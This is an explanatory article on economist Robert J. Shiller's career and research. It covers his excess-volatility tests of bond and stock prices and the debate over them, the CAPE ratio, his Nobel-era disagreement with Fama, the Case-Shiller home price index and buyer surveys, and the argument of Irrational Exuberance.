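# Robert J. Shiller: his career and his work on markets, home prices and economic narratives

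## Education, posts and honors

Robert J. Shiller (born March 29, 1946) is an American economist who studies what moves stock, bond and home prices. He taught at Yale University for about forty years and shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Eugene Fama and Lars Peter Hansen of the University of Chicago. When Shiller started out, most financial economists treated a market price as the best available estimate of what an asset is worth. He tested that belief against long records of share prices and dividends, and then against home sales. He also sent investors questionnaires asking why they had bought or sold. Later he studied the stories people tell about the economy, such as the old fear that machines will take everyone's work.

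### From Detroit to MIT

Shiller comes from Detroit, and as a child he wanted to be a scientist. As a teenager he happened to read Paul Samuelson's textbook *Economics* and liked how much of daily life it could explain, according to *Robert Shiller*, a biography from the Kiel Institute, a German economics institute that gave him a prize in 2018. He spent two years at Kalamazoo College in Michigan, then moved to the University of Michigan, where he earned his BA in 1967.

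He switched to economics in his third year of college. Asked why in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Robert J. Shiller* (2013), he answered "I don't exactly know". He would also have liked to be a chemist, a physicist, a medical researcher and a writer, and he thought it one of the tragedies of ordinary life that young people have to pick. One of his influences was a college professor, whom he did not name, who combined psychology with economics in a way that "sounded very real to me". He told PBS that his one regret about choosing economics was that it is not an exact science, and he did not think anybody could make it one.

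After graduating, he still had no settled plan. According to the Kiel Institute, he walked so far while thinking it over that he broke a bone in his foot, then entered the doctoral program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) more or less by chance. He earned a master's degree there in 1968 and a PhD in 1972. Samuelson was one of his teachers. His thesis adviser was Franco Modigliani, an economist famous for work on how companies finance themselves, and Shiller has credited him with connecting his work to real problems.

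### The thesis and the 1979 paper on interest rates

The thesis was about bonds, and it takes a few definitions to see what was at stake in it. A bond is a promise of payments on fixed dates. Its present value is what that stream of payments is worth today, after discounting the later ones, and the discount rate is the yearly rate at which a buyer marks future payments down. Suppose a bond pays 100 dollars in one year and another 100 in two. At a discount rate of 5 percent the first payment is worth 100/1.05, or 95.24 dollars, and the second 100/1.05², or 90.70 dollars, so the bond is worth 185.94 dollars today. At 10 percent the same two payments are worth only 173.55 dollars. The payments have not changed at all. (This matters for everything Shiller did later, because anyone defending a jumpy market can reply that the discount rate jumped.)

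Someone with money to lend for two years can lend it for the full two years, or lend it for one year and then again for another. If the one-year rate is 3 percent today and everybody expects 5 percent next year, the two routes pay about the same only when the two-year rate is about 4 percent. Economists call the pattern of interest rates across loans of different lengths the term structure. The expectations theory of the term structure generalizes this example, so that a long-term rate is an average of the short-term rates people expect over the life of the loan, plus perhaps a constant premium for tying the money up.

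Shiller's thesis, *Rational expectations and the structure of interest rates* (1972), examined whether long-term rates reflect the short-term rates that lenders expect in the future. Lenders' expectations cannot be observed directly, but the rational expectations approach assumes that people's forecasts use all available information and are not systematically wrong. A forecast may still miss, even badly, but the misses should follow no pattern that somebody could have spotted beforehand. Under that assumption, a researcher can test the theory against actual rates. Modigliani and Shiller published a joint paper on the subject in 1973 that also considered inflation.

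The efficient markets hypothesis, the claim that asset prices already reflect all available information, applies a similar idea to prices in general. It dominated finance when Shiller began, and there were good reasons to believe it. If a share were visibly too cheap, competing investors would buy it until it was not. There was also evidence. According to the Nobel Prize's *Robert J. Shiller*, Fama demonstrated in the 1960s that stock price movements are impossible to predict in the short term, which is what one would expect if prices already reflected the news. Rational expectations was spreading through macroeconomics in the same years (Shiller wrote a 44-page critical review of it in 1978), so the two ideas reinforced each other.

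But the evidence covered only part of the hypothesis. Prices that nobody can predict from one week to the next might still drift far from any sensible value over ten years, and tests of short-term movements would be unlikely to detect that drift.

Shiller studied how much prices move, whereas earlier researchers had tested whether anyone could predict them. He first applied this approach to bonds, in "The Volatility of Long-Term Interest Rates and Expectations Models of the Term Structure", published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in December 1979. In these models, a long-term rate is essentially an average of expected short-term rates, so it should move less than they do. If the short-term rate jumps this year and people expect it to come back down, a twenty-year rate should hardly change. Shiller tested this on six sets of American and British data and concluded that long-term rates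 looked too volatile for the theory.

A follow-up, Shiller (1980), in *Alternative Tests of Rational Expectations Models*, has the test in a form that is easy to check. Buy a bond with $n$ periods left to run, hold it for one period, and sell it. Write $\sigma(H)$ for the standard deviation of the return (its typical distance from its own average) and $\sigma(r)$ for that of the one-period interest rate. If the expectations theory holds, and short-term rates fluctuate around a stable average, then

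$$\sigma(H) \le a_n\,\sigma(r), \qquad a_n=\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma^{2n}}{1-\gamma^{2}}}, \qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{1+C},$$

where $C$ is the interest the bond pays each period. For bonds of a few years $a_n$ is close to the square root of $n$. The reason there is a ceiling at all is that, in this theory, only news about future short-term rates can make the bond's return surprising. The same news is what makes short-term rates vary in the first place, so their variance limits how much of it there can be.

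Shiller applied this to US Treasury notes of nine maturities, from six months to four and a half years, with two observations a year from 1955 to the early 1970s. The six-month rate had a standard deviation of 0.81 percentage points per half-year. For the longest notes, the multiplier of 2.9 gives a ceiling of about 2.4 points, but the actual figure was 3.4. Notes of up to eighteen months stayed under their ceilings. Those of two years or more exceeded theirs, though by Shiller's own confidence limits the excess at two and two and a half years could be due to chance. The excess was also smaller than the one he had found for very long bonds in 1979.

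This evidence is weaker than it first appears because it depends on the assumption of a "stable average". Thomas Sargent, another leading economist of expectations, had tested the same theory on similar data in 1979 and appeared to confirm it. Shiller replied that Sargent had analyzed changes in interest rates instead of their levels, and so had in effect assumed that short-term rates have infinite variance. Under that assumption, no amount of volatility could contradict the theory. This criticism of Sargent's test seems right, but it also exposes a weakness in Shiller's, because if short-term rates do wander without limit, his test has no upper limit on volatility either. Shiller more or less granted the general point. Discussing another economist's decision to subtract trends from the data first, he wrote that tests of this type must ultimately depend on prior judgments about which assumptions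 are reasonable.

Shiller's test holds the premium on long bonds constant, but a varying premium would also make bond returns more volatile without anyone being irrational. *On Expectations, Term Premiums and the Volatility of Long-Term Interest Rates* extended his bound to that case, to find how much the premium would have to vary for the efficient-markets account to hold. The paper also explored whether prices could be too volatile yet leave no profit after trading costs. Other economists objected that volatility tests reject too readily in small samples.

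None of this vindicated the simple theory. When Shiller, Campbell and Schoenholtz (1983) returned to it in the *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*, economists had repeatedly rejected it in tests but still used it in discussions of policy.

The same reasoning applies to the stock market, with dividends in place of short-term rates and a share price in place of the long-term rate. If a price is a forecast of something smooth, it ought to be fairly smooth itself. Shiller compared share prices with dividends in a 1981 paper in the *American Economic Review*, which became his most famous.

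### Pennsylvania, Yale and behavioral finance

Shiller was an assistant professor at the University of Minnesota from 1972 to 1974, then an associate professor at the University of Pennsylvania until 1981, when he became a full professor there with a second appointment in finance at its Wharton School. While an associate professor, he spent a good deal of time away, visiting MIT, Harvard and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. He also joined the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organization that most prominent American economists belong to. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2015) dates his position as research associate there from 1979; other biographies give 1980.

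He moved to Yale in 1982 and stayed there. At a press conference in 2013, he said that the economics department had attracted him "not just for the intellectual depth, but for the morality", as quoted in the Yale Alumni Magazine's *Nobel-winning economist Shiller knows both prices and values*. John Campbell, who was a doctoral student at Yale when Shiller arrived and is now a well-known financial economist, interviewed him at length in 2003 and wrote that Shiller's arrival "set the course of my career". The two wrote several papers together in the 1980s, mostly on testing whether prices match present values.

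Shiller met Richard Thaler, then at Cornell University, in the same year as the move. Shiller (2017) recalled in a column that during his brief visit to Cornell, the two took a long walk across the campus and found that they had similar ideas and research goals. Both were drawn to what economists now call behavioral finance, the study of financial markets that draws on psychology and does not assume that investors are fully rational. Shiller had liked the same combination of economics and psychology in his Michigan professor. His wife is a psychologist, and he has said that this helped to shape his thinking.

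Shiller and Thaler ran workshops on the subject at the National Bureau of Economic Research for about 25 years. The first was in 1991 according to Shiller's column, or June 1990 according to his CV. The Russell Sage Foundation, which funds social science, also supported the series, and according to the foundation's *Robert Shiller*, he received several of its grants. The workshops gave people in a small field a regular place to present work that many of their colleagues disliked. Shiller remembered antagonism throughout those years, and at times what looked to him like real animus. He also admitted that the profession can't have been uniformly hostile, since the American Economic Association elected him and Thaler president one after the other.

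From 1994 to 2007 he ran a parallel series on psychology in macroeconomics with George Akerlof, who had made his name with a paper on markets where sellers know more than buyers. The two later wrote two books for general readers. *Animal Spirits* (2009), named after a phrase of John Maynard Keynes, argues that confidence, stories and a sense of fairness help to drive booms and slumps. *Phishing for Phools* (2015), on manipulation and deception, argues that competitive markets reward sellers for exploiting people's weaknesses as well as for serving their needs.

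### Teaching, columns and honors

Shiller worked hard to reach readers and students outside the profession. His lecture course on financial markets appeared free online through Open Yale Courses and later, in a second version, on Coursera, a commercial course site. The introduction to the Nobel Prize's *Robert J. Shiller* (2014), a conversation with him, gives the online audience as more than 100,000 students. In the term after the Nobel announcement, he took on Yale's introductory macroeconomics class, remarking that freshmen tend to be very critical of their professors.

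He has also written for newspapers for many years. *Robert J. Shiller*, a profile from the American retirement-fund company TIAA, lists his two regular columns: "Finance in the 21st Century" for Project Syndicate, which distributes commentary to papers around the world, and "Economic View" for *The New York Times*. His Project Syndicate columns date back to 2003.

The Econometric Society elected Shiller a fellow in 1980, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in 1994 and the American Philosophical Society in 2003. TIAA gave him its Paul A. Samuelson Award twice, in 1996 for his book *Macro Markets* and in 2009 for *Animal Spirits*, and he also won the Deutsche Bank Prize in Financial Economics in 2009. In 2011 the *American Economic Review* included his 1981 paper in its centenary list of the twenty most important papers it had published. The paper was the most recent on the list. He shared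 the Nobel prize equally with Fama and Hansen in October 2013 and was president of the American Economic Association in 2016.

Yale made Shiller a Sterling Professor, its highest faculty rank, in 2013. He retired during the 2021–22 academic year, as the Yale Alumni Magazine's *Faculty of arts and sciences* (2022) reported, and is now professor emeritus. Many web pages still list Sterling Professor as his current title.

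## Stock prices, dividends and the Nobel prize

### The 1981 test

A share entitles its owner to dividends, the payments a company makes to shareholders out of its profits. An owner can also sell the share, but the buyer is paying for the later dividends. In the simplest version of the efficient markets hypothesis, a share's price is the best available forecast of the present value of all its future dividends, discounted at a constant rate. In *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?* (1981), Shiller asked whether American share prices had moved as such a forecast would.

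Take the price in January 1900. Anyone can now look up the dividends that American companies paid from 1900 on, discount them back, and work out what an investor with perfect foresight would have paid that month. Call this figure $p^*$, the actual price $p$, and the forecast error $u$, so that

$$p^* = p + u.$$

If $p$ really is the best forecast, the error $u$ can't be correlated with it. Suppose high prices usually turned out to be too high. Investors could then have improved their forecasts by marking every high price down a little, so the original price wasn't the best forecast after all. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a sum of two uncorrelated quantities is the sum of their variances, which gives

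$$\mathrm{var}(p^*) = \mathrm{var}(p) + \mathrm{var}(u) \ge \mathrm{var}(p).$$

So the price should vary no more than $p^*$. Likewise, someone who knows little about the weather a month ahead should always predict temperatures close to the seasonal average, so the predictions will vary less than the actual temperatures. Shiller asked his readers to imagine a local forecaster whose predictions swung widely while the weather barely changed.

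Shiller used two sets of data. The first was the Standard and Poor's Composite index and its dividends from 1871 to 1979, adjusted for inflation. The second covered the thirty companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average in 1928, followed through mergers and name changes up to 1979.

Prices and dividends both grow over a century, and a growing series has no fixed average to vary around. Shiller therefore fitted a line to the logarithm of the real price and divided both series by that growth path, about 1.5 percent a year for the Standard and Poor's data. He set the discount rate for the detrended series equal to the average dividend divided by the average price, 6.989/145.5, or 4.8 percent. He didn't know the dividends after 1978, so he set $p^*$ for 1979 equal to the average detrended price and worked backward one year at a time. That guess affects the 1970s figures a good deal but has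 a weight of well under 1 percent in the 1871 figure.

| Standard deviation | Standard and Poor's, 1871–1979 | Modified Dow, 1928–1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual price, $p$ | 50.12 | 355.9 |
| Perfect-foresight price, $p^*$ | 8.968 | 26.80 |
| Yearly change in actual price | 25.24 | 239.5 |
| Ceiling on yearly change, given dividends | 4.777 | 32.56 |

The actual price should have varied less than $p^*$, but it varied 5.6 times as much in one data set and 13 times as much in the other. The last two rows compare the variability of yearly price changes with the maximum that the variability of actual dividends could justify. Prices exceeded that maximum too, and this comparison doesn't depend on the guess about 1979.

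$p^*$ is so smooth because it averages dividends over decades. Even in the Great Depression, Standard and Poor's dividends were substantially below their growth path (by 10 to 25 percent) in only four years. A few bad years have little effect on a present value, so later dividends cannot account for the crash of 1929 to 1932.

Stephen LeRoy and Richard Porter independently reached a similar conclusion from postwar data. Economists call this finding excess volatility, meaning that asset prices move more than news about future payments can justify.

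Shiller saw two ways to rescue the hypothesis. One was to let the discount rate vary. He pointed out that if it can vary without restriction, nobody can test the hypothesis, because some series of discount rates will always reproduce the prices. He therefore calculated how much the rate would have to vary. For the Standard and Poor's data, it would need a standard deviation of at least 4.36 percentage points, which means a normal range of about −4 to 13.5 percent a year after inflation. For the Dow, the range was −8 to 17 percent. The other way was to assume that investors had feared disasters that never came. He admitted that nobody could be sure those fears were mistaken, but called the explanation "academic" because it rests on things that nobody can observe.

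### Wandering trends and smoothed dividends

Critics mostly objected to the detrending. Shiller had assumed that dividends keep returning to a fixed growth path, much as his bond test assumed a stable average for interest rates. If dividends instead follow a random walk, in which each year's change is unpredictable, news that raises this year's dividend by 10 percent also raises every expected later dividend by 10 percent, and a rational buyer should immediately pay 10 percent more. Over a century, such a price would move far from any trend line fitted to it afterwards, even if buyers had priced the stock rationally throughout.

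Allan Kleidon pursued this objection with simulations. Merton (1985), a party to the dispute, surveyed it in *On the Current State of the Stock Market Rationality Hypothesis*. By his account, Kleidon found evidence that actual prices and dividends do not return to a fixed trend. Kleidon also showed that simulated prices could fail Shiller's test even when they were perfectly rational, if dividends did not return to a fixed trend. He published the work in the *Journal of Political Economy* as *Variance Bounds Tests and Stock Price Valuation Models* (Kleidon, 1986).

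In *Dividend Variability and Variance Bounds Tests for the Rationality of Stock Market Prices*, Marsh and Merton (1986) began with how managers set dividends. If managers dislike sudden changes and each year pay out 5 percent of the average share price over the past ten years, dividends are smoother than prices by construction, and $p^*$, which averages the dividends, is smoother still. The price will then fail the test even if it is rational. Merton reported that Shiller's inequality exactly reverses under a dividend policy of this general kind, which makes it "wholly unreliable" as a test of rationality.

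Both criticisms of the 1981 inequality seem right, but a flawed test of rationality is not evidence that the market is rational. Merton accepted that if profits and dividends tend to return to their long-run averages, it is hard to believe that share prices follow economic fundamentals alone. He thought the answer would depend on how economists model uncertainty about the future. He was also more specific than Shiller about the disasters that investors may have feared but that never came. In the early 1930s, some may have thought that nationalization of industry or mass bankruptcy had become likely.

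Marsh and Merton went on to estimate their model of dividends on real data in 1987. Campbell and Shiller (1988), in *Interpreting Cointegrated Models*, answered by making up data in which the logarithm of dividends followed a random walk, so that no manager was smoothing anything, and the price was a rational forecast plus some persistent random noise. The made-up data gave results very similar to Marsh and Merton's. So their equation could not distinguish managers who smooth dividends from prices that are noisy. (Nor could it rule the managers out.)

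Other economists built tests that would remain valid under a random walk. In *Dividend Innovations and Stock Price Volatility*, Kenneth West derived a bound that applies to the surprises in prices and dividends rather than to their distance from a trend. He found the variance of price surprises up to twenty times too large. Gregory Mankiw, David Romer and Matthew Shapiro compared the market price with a naive forecast based only on the current dividend. A rational price should be closer to $p^*$ on average than the naive forecast is, but in their data the market price was not.

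Merton replied to this last test with a hypothetical, rationally priced stock that pays no dividend for many years. As that period grows longer, the random error in the test grows faster than the quantity it is supposed to measure, so almost any result could be due to chance. He also had a broader worry that dozens of researchers were testing their theories on the same history. If 3,000 students each flip a coin until it comes up tails, the odds are better than even that at least one starts with twelve heads in a row. A researcher who hears only about that student will conclude that she has a gift for flipping heads. Merton applied this concern to evidence on both sides, and no statistic can really solve the problem, because there has been only one American stock market to study.

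### Ratios in place of trends

Campbell and Shiller's main answer to the objection about trends was to stop using one. If prices and dividends both wander, but wander together, then the ratio between them stays within bounds, and a researcher can study the ratio. Campbell and Shiller (1988), in *Stock Prices, Earnings, and Expected Dividends*, used an approximation that, with a constant discount rate, comes to

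$$\delta_t = \text{constant} - \sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\rho^{\,j}\,E_t[\Delta d_{t+j}],$$

where $\delta_t$ is the logarithm of the dividend-price ratio, $\Delta d$ is the growth of real dividends, $E_t$ means the forecast made at time $t$, and $\rho$ is 0.936. When shares are expensive relative to dividends, in other words, investors should be expecting dividends to grow quickly.

To see whether dividends did, they estimated a vector autoregression, a set of equations that forecast each of several variables from the past values of all of them. The variables were the dividend-price ratio, dividend growth, and the ratio of the past thirty years' average earnings to the price. Investors surely knew things that the equations left out, but under this theory the price already reflected that knowledge, and the equations included the price.

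The actual dividend-price ratio had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ratio the forecasts justified. With a constant discount rate, yearly returns were nearly four times as variable as they should have been, but their correlation with the justified returns was 0.92. This suggests that prices usually moved in the right direction but went too far. When Campbell and Shiller let the discount rate move with short-term interest rates, returns were still about twice as variable as they should have been, so interest rates may explain a fair part of the excess, but not all.

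In the same paper, Campbell and Shiller reported the finding that investors remember: high prices relative to past earnings tended to come before poor returns. The ratio of the past ten years' average real earnings to the current price accounted for 4 percent of the variation in real returns over the next year, 11 percent over three years and 40 percent over ten. With thirty years of earnings, the ten-year figure was 57 percent. Campbell and Shiller argued that this predictability and excess volatility are one phenomenon, because if a price is too high for the dividends that follow, the buyer will earn too little.

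A figure like 40 percent calls for some caution, though. The years from 1871 to 1987 contain fewer than twelve separate decades, so the standard tests Campbell and Shiller used rely on a small sample, even with a correction for overlapping periods. The basic result has still held up reasonably well. Anghel and Caraiani (2021) titled their reappraisal of the 1981 paper *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So*.

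### The CAPE ratio

The cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, or CAPE, is the inverse of the measure that used ten years of earnings. It divides a stock index's real price by its average real earnings over the past ten years. Benjamin Graham and David Dodd had already recommended averaging at least five years of earnings, and preferably seven to ten, in their manual *Security Analysis*.

Suppose an index stands at 2,000, and its companies earned 100 dollars per unit of the index in each of nine years, then only 20 in a recession year. These earnings are in today's money, so 80 dollars earned when consumer prices were 20 percent lower counts as 100. The ordinary price-earnings ratio uses only the last year's earnings, so it is 2,000/20, or 100, which makes shares look very expensive just when profits are about to recover. The CAPE uses average earnings over all ten years, which are 92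 dollars, so it is 2,000/92, or about 21.7.

Campbell and Shiller returned to the subject in 1998, when American shares were very expensive by this measure. They found that high ratios had historically preceded weak share prices rather than fast dividend growth, and they used regressions to forecast real returns near zero over the next ten years. The forecast was too pessimistic for the decade to 2007, when share prices rose well ahead of inflation, but the crash of 2008 soon erased most of the gain.

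By 2026 the ratio was high again. A chart dated September 9 in *Shiller CAPE Ratio* (Leger, 2026) put it at 40.3, compared with an average of 32.6 over the previous ten years. Leger's model, based on the ratio, implied returns of 1.3 percent a year before inflation over the next sixteen years. Leger also stressed that the ratio has limited power to predict returns over one to five years, which fits what Campbell and Shiller found in 1988.

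Professional investors have lost some of their respect for the CAPE. Fortune (2021) called it arguably the gold standard for judging whether stocks are cheap, but Fortune (2024) quoted investment executives who thought its best days might be over. Since the early 1990s, the market had been cheaper than its long-run average for only a few months, after the 2008 crash, so anyone who waited for an average price stayed out of the market for most of three decades. Dimensional, a fund company that Fama has long advised, calculated that American shares gained almost 49 percent after inflation between January 2021 and November 2025, despite a high CAPE at the start. Five years is too short to refute a claim about ten years, but the three decades are harder to dismiss and suggest that the average itself may have changed.

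There are at least two reasons why it might have, and one is accounting. Jeremy Siegel, who had written a paper with Shiller in 1979, has argued that newer American rules make companies write down assets that have lost value, where older rules let them wait, so reported profits now fall further in a crisis. In the example above, the recession year raises the CAPE from 20 to 21.7 and continues to raise it for ten years. If a crisis in 1930 would have reduced reported earnings less, today's ratio is too high to compare with the old ones. Campbell and Shiller had conceded in 1988 that accounting definitions change over time in ways that are hard to document.

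Low interest rates are the other reason. If bonds pay almost nothing, investors may sensibly accept a lower return on shares and pay more for them. In 2020, Shiller and two co-authors responded by proposing the excess CAPE yield, which is the inverse of the CAPE minus the yield on ten-year government bonds after inflation. A CAPE of 33 is a yield of 3 percent. If bonds yield −1 percent after inflation, the excess is 4 percentage points, and shares look fairly attractive beside bonds even at that price.

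The excess CAPE yield accounts for interest rates but not for the accounting problem. On April 15, 2026, GuruFocus' *Shiller PE*, a page of market data, showed a CAPE of 38.7 and an excess yield of only 1.49 percent. These numbers imply a real bond yield of about 1.1 percent, which made low interest rates a much weaker justification for high share prices than they had been in 2020.

### The 2013 prize and the disagreement with Fama

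The prize committee treated the laureates' work as parts of one body of evidence. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2013* (2013), nobody can predict share and bond prices over the next few days or weeks, but it is quite possible to foresee their broad course over three to five years. Fama's research supported the claim about short-term prices, and Shiller's supported the claim about longer periods. FA Magazine (2013) noted that Fama's research also helped bring about index funds, which buy the whole market instead of trying to pick winners. Hansen had devised a statistical method for testing theories of asset prices without specifying every detail of the economy, and it proved well suited to testing whether rational attitudes to risk could explain the longer swings.

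The Academy attributed those swings both to changes in risk and in people's attitudes to risk and to behavioral biases and obstacles to trading, according to NBER's *Lars P. Hansen, Robert J. Shiller, and Eugene Fama Shared Nobel Prize*.

Fama and Shiller largely agree on the pattern. Fama and his colleague Kenneth French had published strong evidence that returns over several years are predictable. They attributed this to changes in the discount rate, the return investors require, rather than to investors' mistakes. In a recession, people worry about their jobs and become less willing to hold risky assets, so they buy shares only at prices low enough to promise a high return. Prices fall, and returns over the following years are high on average. In a boom, the reverse happens.

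Shiller reads the same record as evidence that psychology influences prices. In 2003 he wrote that excess volatility seemed, "to some observers at least", to imply that prices change for no fundamental reason at all. His Nobel lecture, *Speculative Asset Prices* (2014), emphasized psychological and sociological influences on prices, and even epidemiological ones, in which ideas about the market can spread from person to person like a disease.

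How much a change in the discount rate moves prices depends on how long it lasts. With Shiller's 1981 figures, a rise from 4.8 to 5.8 percent lowers the justified price by about 1 percent if it lasts one year, but by 17 percent if it is permanent. So modest changes in attitudes to risk could move prices a lot if they persisted. Shiller's calculation of the swings required already allowed for a good deal of persistence, and he still got a range that included strongly negative rates. However, that calculation uses the fixed trend that Kleidon objected to.

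Fama's side can also point to the record of professional investors, who should be able to profit if prices stray far from value. Merton cited Michael Jensen's study of 115 mutual funds from 1945 to 1964. After expenses and an adjustment for risk, the funds returned an average of 1.1 percentage points a year less than the market. This is good evidence that mispricing is hard to exploit but weaker evidence that there is none, because a signal that explains 4 percent of next year's returns won't much help a fund manager whose clients leave after two bad years.

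Researchers probably can't settle the disagreement between Fama and Shiller from records of prices and dividends, because a change in the discount rate and a change of mood can produce the same numbers. But they can ask buyers what returns they expect. If Fama is right, people who buy at very high prices would knowingly accept low returns, whereas if Shiller is right, many of them would expect prices to keep rising.

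## Home prices, investor surveys and Irrational Exuberance

Shiller surveyed buyers, most of whom had just bought a house. To compare their answers with actual prices, he needed a decent measure of home prices, which the United States lacked in the mid-1980s. Karl Case, an economist at Wellesley College near Boston, had run into the same problem while studying Boston's housing boom. In *Is There a Bubble in the Housing Market*, Case and Shiller (2003) recalled Case's 1986 estimate that incomes, jobs, building costs and other fundamentals should have raised Boston prices by about 15 percent. Prices instead rose by more than 140 percent before the boom ended. Case suspected a bubble, and he and Shiller began to build better data.

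### Repeat sales

Newspapers at the time reported the median price of the houses sold each quarter. The trouble with a median or an average is that different houses sell each time. Suppose a town has three houses, each of which sells twice:

| House | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | $110,000 | – |
| B | – | $200,000 | $240,000 |
| C | $300,000 | – | $420,000 |
| Average sale price | $200,000 | $155,000 | $330,000 |

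Every house gained value, yet the average sale price fell by 22.5 percent in 2001 and then more than doubled.

A repeat-sales index avoids this by comparing each house only with itself. House A rose by 10 percent in the first year and house B by 20 percent in the second, which together make 32 percent. House C rose by 40 percent over the two years, so the houses disagree a little. Write $b_1$ and $b_2$ for the logarithms of the index in 2001 and 2002, with the index at 1 in 2000. The three houses then give

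$$b_1=\ln 1.10,\qquad b_2-b_1=\ln 1.20,\qquad b_2=\ln 1.40.$$

No pair of numbers satisfies all three equations, so the method uses the pair with the smallest sum of squared errors. The resulting index is 100, then 112.2, then 137.3.

Three other economists, Bailey, Muth and Nourse, had published this regression in 1963. In *Prices of Single Family Homes Since 1970* (1987), Case and Shiller gave less weight to houses with long gaps between sales. Over a long gap, a house's price can diverge from the general trend because of its upkeep or neighborhood, so its sales are a less reliable guide to the market. They ran the regression once, estimated how the squared errors grew with the gap between sales, and used that estimate to set the weights for a second run. If house C counted half as much as the others, the 2002 index would be 135.9.

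The method discards most of the data. Case and Shiller started with 952,606 recorded sales in Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and the San Francisco area, and ended with 39,210 usable pairs. Homes that rarely sell are underrepresented, and a new house isn't counted until somebody resells it. Renovations are also a problem, because a new kitchen raises the price of a house even in a flat market. Case and Shiller dropped a pair if the records showed a change in the number of rooms, a newly modernized kitchen or bathroom, or a big change in condition, but they could not detect unrecorded improvements.

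Between early 1970 and mid-1986, home prices nearly doubled after inflation in San Francisco and rose 43 percent in Dallas, but they rose less than 5 percent in Atlanta and Chicago.

Case and Shiller then used these indexes in *The Efficiency of the Market for Single-Family Homes* (1989) to test whether the housing market was efficient. An index reading that is too high by chance exaggerates one year's growth and understates the next year's, which can create false patterns. To avoid this, they split the sales at random into two halves, built an index from each, and used one index to forecast the other. A price change in one year tended to be followed by a change in the same direction the next year, 25 to 50 percent as large, so after a 10 percent rise a buyer could expect another 2.5 to 5 percent. Case and Shiller found the same persistence in a 1990 follow-up.

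This was a much cruder inefficiency than any Shiller had found in share prices, which are very hard to predict over short periods. It persisted because it was hard to exploit. Selling a house meant paying an agent about 6 percent and then moving out, and there was no practical way to bet against a house one didn't own. Someone who had to buy anyway could profit by timing the purchase, but the forecast was for the city as a whole, and the price of any single house remained largely unpredictable.

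In 1991 Case and Shiller founded Case Shiller Weiss with the entrepreneur Allan Weiss to produce the indexes commercially. Fiserv, a financial technology firm, bought the company in 2002. In 2003 Christopher Mayer, an economist discussing Case and Shiller's paper, complained that he couldn't easily find their local figures on the internet. Standard & Poor's began publishing the indexes in 2006 under the name S&P/Case-Shiller, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange listed futures contracts based on them. Shiller hoped homeowners would be able to use the contracts to insure themselves against falling prices, but few people have ever traded them.

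### Asking people why they bought or sold

On October 19, 1987, American share prices fell by more than 20 percent. That week Shiller mailed questionnaires to 2,000 wealthy individuals and 1,000 professional investors, and received 605 and 284 replies, respectively. He listed the main news stories of the preceding days and asked how important each had been to them. Respondents rated the fall in prices itself most important, and no news from outside the market seemed to account for the crash. As far as they could explain their selling, they sold because prices were falling. Shiller and two Japanese colleagues later questioned institutions in Japan, and *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash* reported that the fall in American share prices had been foremost in their minds too, ahead of any Japanese news.

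Both buyers and sellers also told Shiller that, before the crash, they had thought the market was overvalued. This answer is less reliable because they already knew that prices had fallen.

The surveys of home buyers had a better design. In the summer of 1988, Case and Shiller sent the same ten-page questionnaire to about 500 recent home buyers in each of four places and received 886 usable replies. Prices were booming in San Francisco and in Anaheim, near Los Angeles, while Boston's boom had just ended and Milwaukee had never had one. Case and Shiller (1988) pointed out in *The Behavior of Home Buyers in Boom and Post-Boom Markets* that different answers from different cities can't be due to the wording of the questions or to national conditions.

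Buyers in Anaheim expected their homes to gain 15.3 percent over the next year, against 6.1 percent in Milwaukee. Many Californians attributed recent price changes to a shortage of land or to the region being a good place to live. Both were already well known in 1988, so they couldn't explain a sudden boom. Many people in all four cities mentioned interest rates, which were practically the same everywhere. None of the 886 respondents cited a number about future supply or demand. In Anaheim, 73 percent blamed "panic buying" for offers above the asking price, yet only 12 percent described their own theory of the market as psychological. After the 1987 crash, by contrast, about two-thirds of American investors had blamed psychology. Case and Shiller guessed that people attribute booms to fundamentals and crashes to panic.

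Case and Shiller repeated the survey in 2003 and then every spring, and Anne Thompson later joined them. *What Have They Been Thinking* (Case, Shiller and Thompson, 2012) reports the results for the whole boom and bust, and a 2014 update extended the series by two years. In 2004, buyers in Orange County, California, expected their homes to gain an average of 17.4 percent a year for ten years. That would have made a $500,000 house worth about $2.5 million.

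These answers bear on the dispute with Fama, because people who knowingly accept a low return don't expect their house to grow fivefold in value. In 2004, home buyers' ten-year expectation for price growth across the four areas was about 6 percentage points above the mortgage rate, so borrowing to buy looked like an excellent deal. The result doesn't necessarily apply to a market full of professional investors, since houses differ from shares and nearly all home buyers are amateurs.

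The one-year forecasts were much more sensible, and if anything too cautious. Across places and years, each extra percentage point of price growth that buyers expected went with an extra 2.3 points of actual growth on average. Case and colleagues concluded that people's excessive expectations were about the distant future, where experience corrects beliefs slowly.

The ten-year figures have some problems. Mayer noted that in 2003 the average answer exceeded 10 percent in every city, while the median was about 5 percent in Milwaukee and 7 or 8 percent in some of the others. So the typical buyer was optimistic, and a minority with huge expectations pulled up the average. Case and colleagues later dropped the top and bottom 5 percent of answers. Some people may also have given their total expected gain over ten years instead of a yearly figure. In 2012 the researchers underlined the words "on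 average" and "each year" in the question, and the average answer fell in all four places. Expectations had been falling since about 2004, but the underlining may explain part of the 2012 drop. The response rate also fell, from 44 percent in 1988 to 14 percent in 2006, just when the market was turning.

More generally, a questionnaire can show what people believed, or at least what they were willing to write down, but not that those beliefs made them buy. These samples also included only buyers, so people who thought prices were unreasonably high and kept renting were never surveyed.

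### The argument of the book

In *Irrational Exuberance*, published in March 2000, Shiller argued that American shares were far too expensive, citing the CAPE ratio as part of his evidence, and tried to explain how they had become so. He defines a speculative bubble as a price rise that feeds on itself as news of gains spreads enthusiasm from person to person. The buyers need not be stupid, and their reasons may be partly true.

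Shiller listed a dozen "precipitating factors" that helped start the rise in stock prices in the 1990s. One was the internet, because people used it every day and could easily believe that it would transform profits. Others were a cut in the capital gains tax, the growth of business news, and new pension plans that made employees choose their own investments. He didn't claim that any of these was enough on its own.

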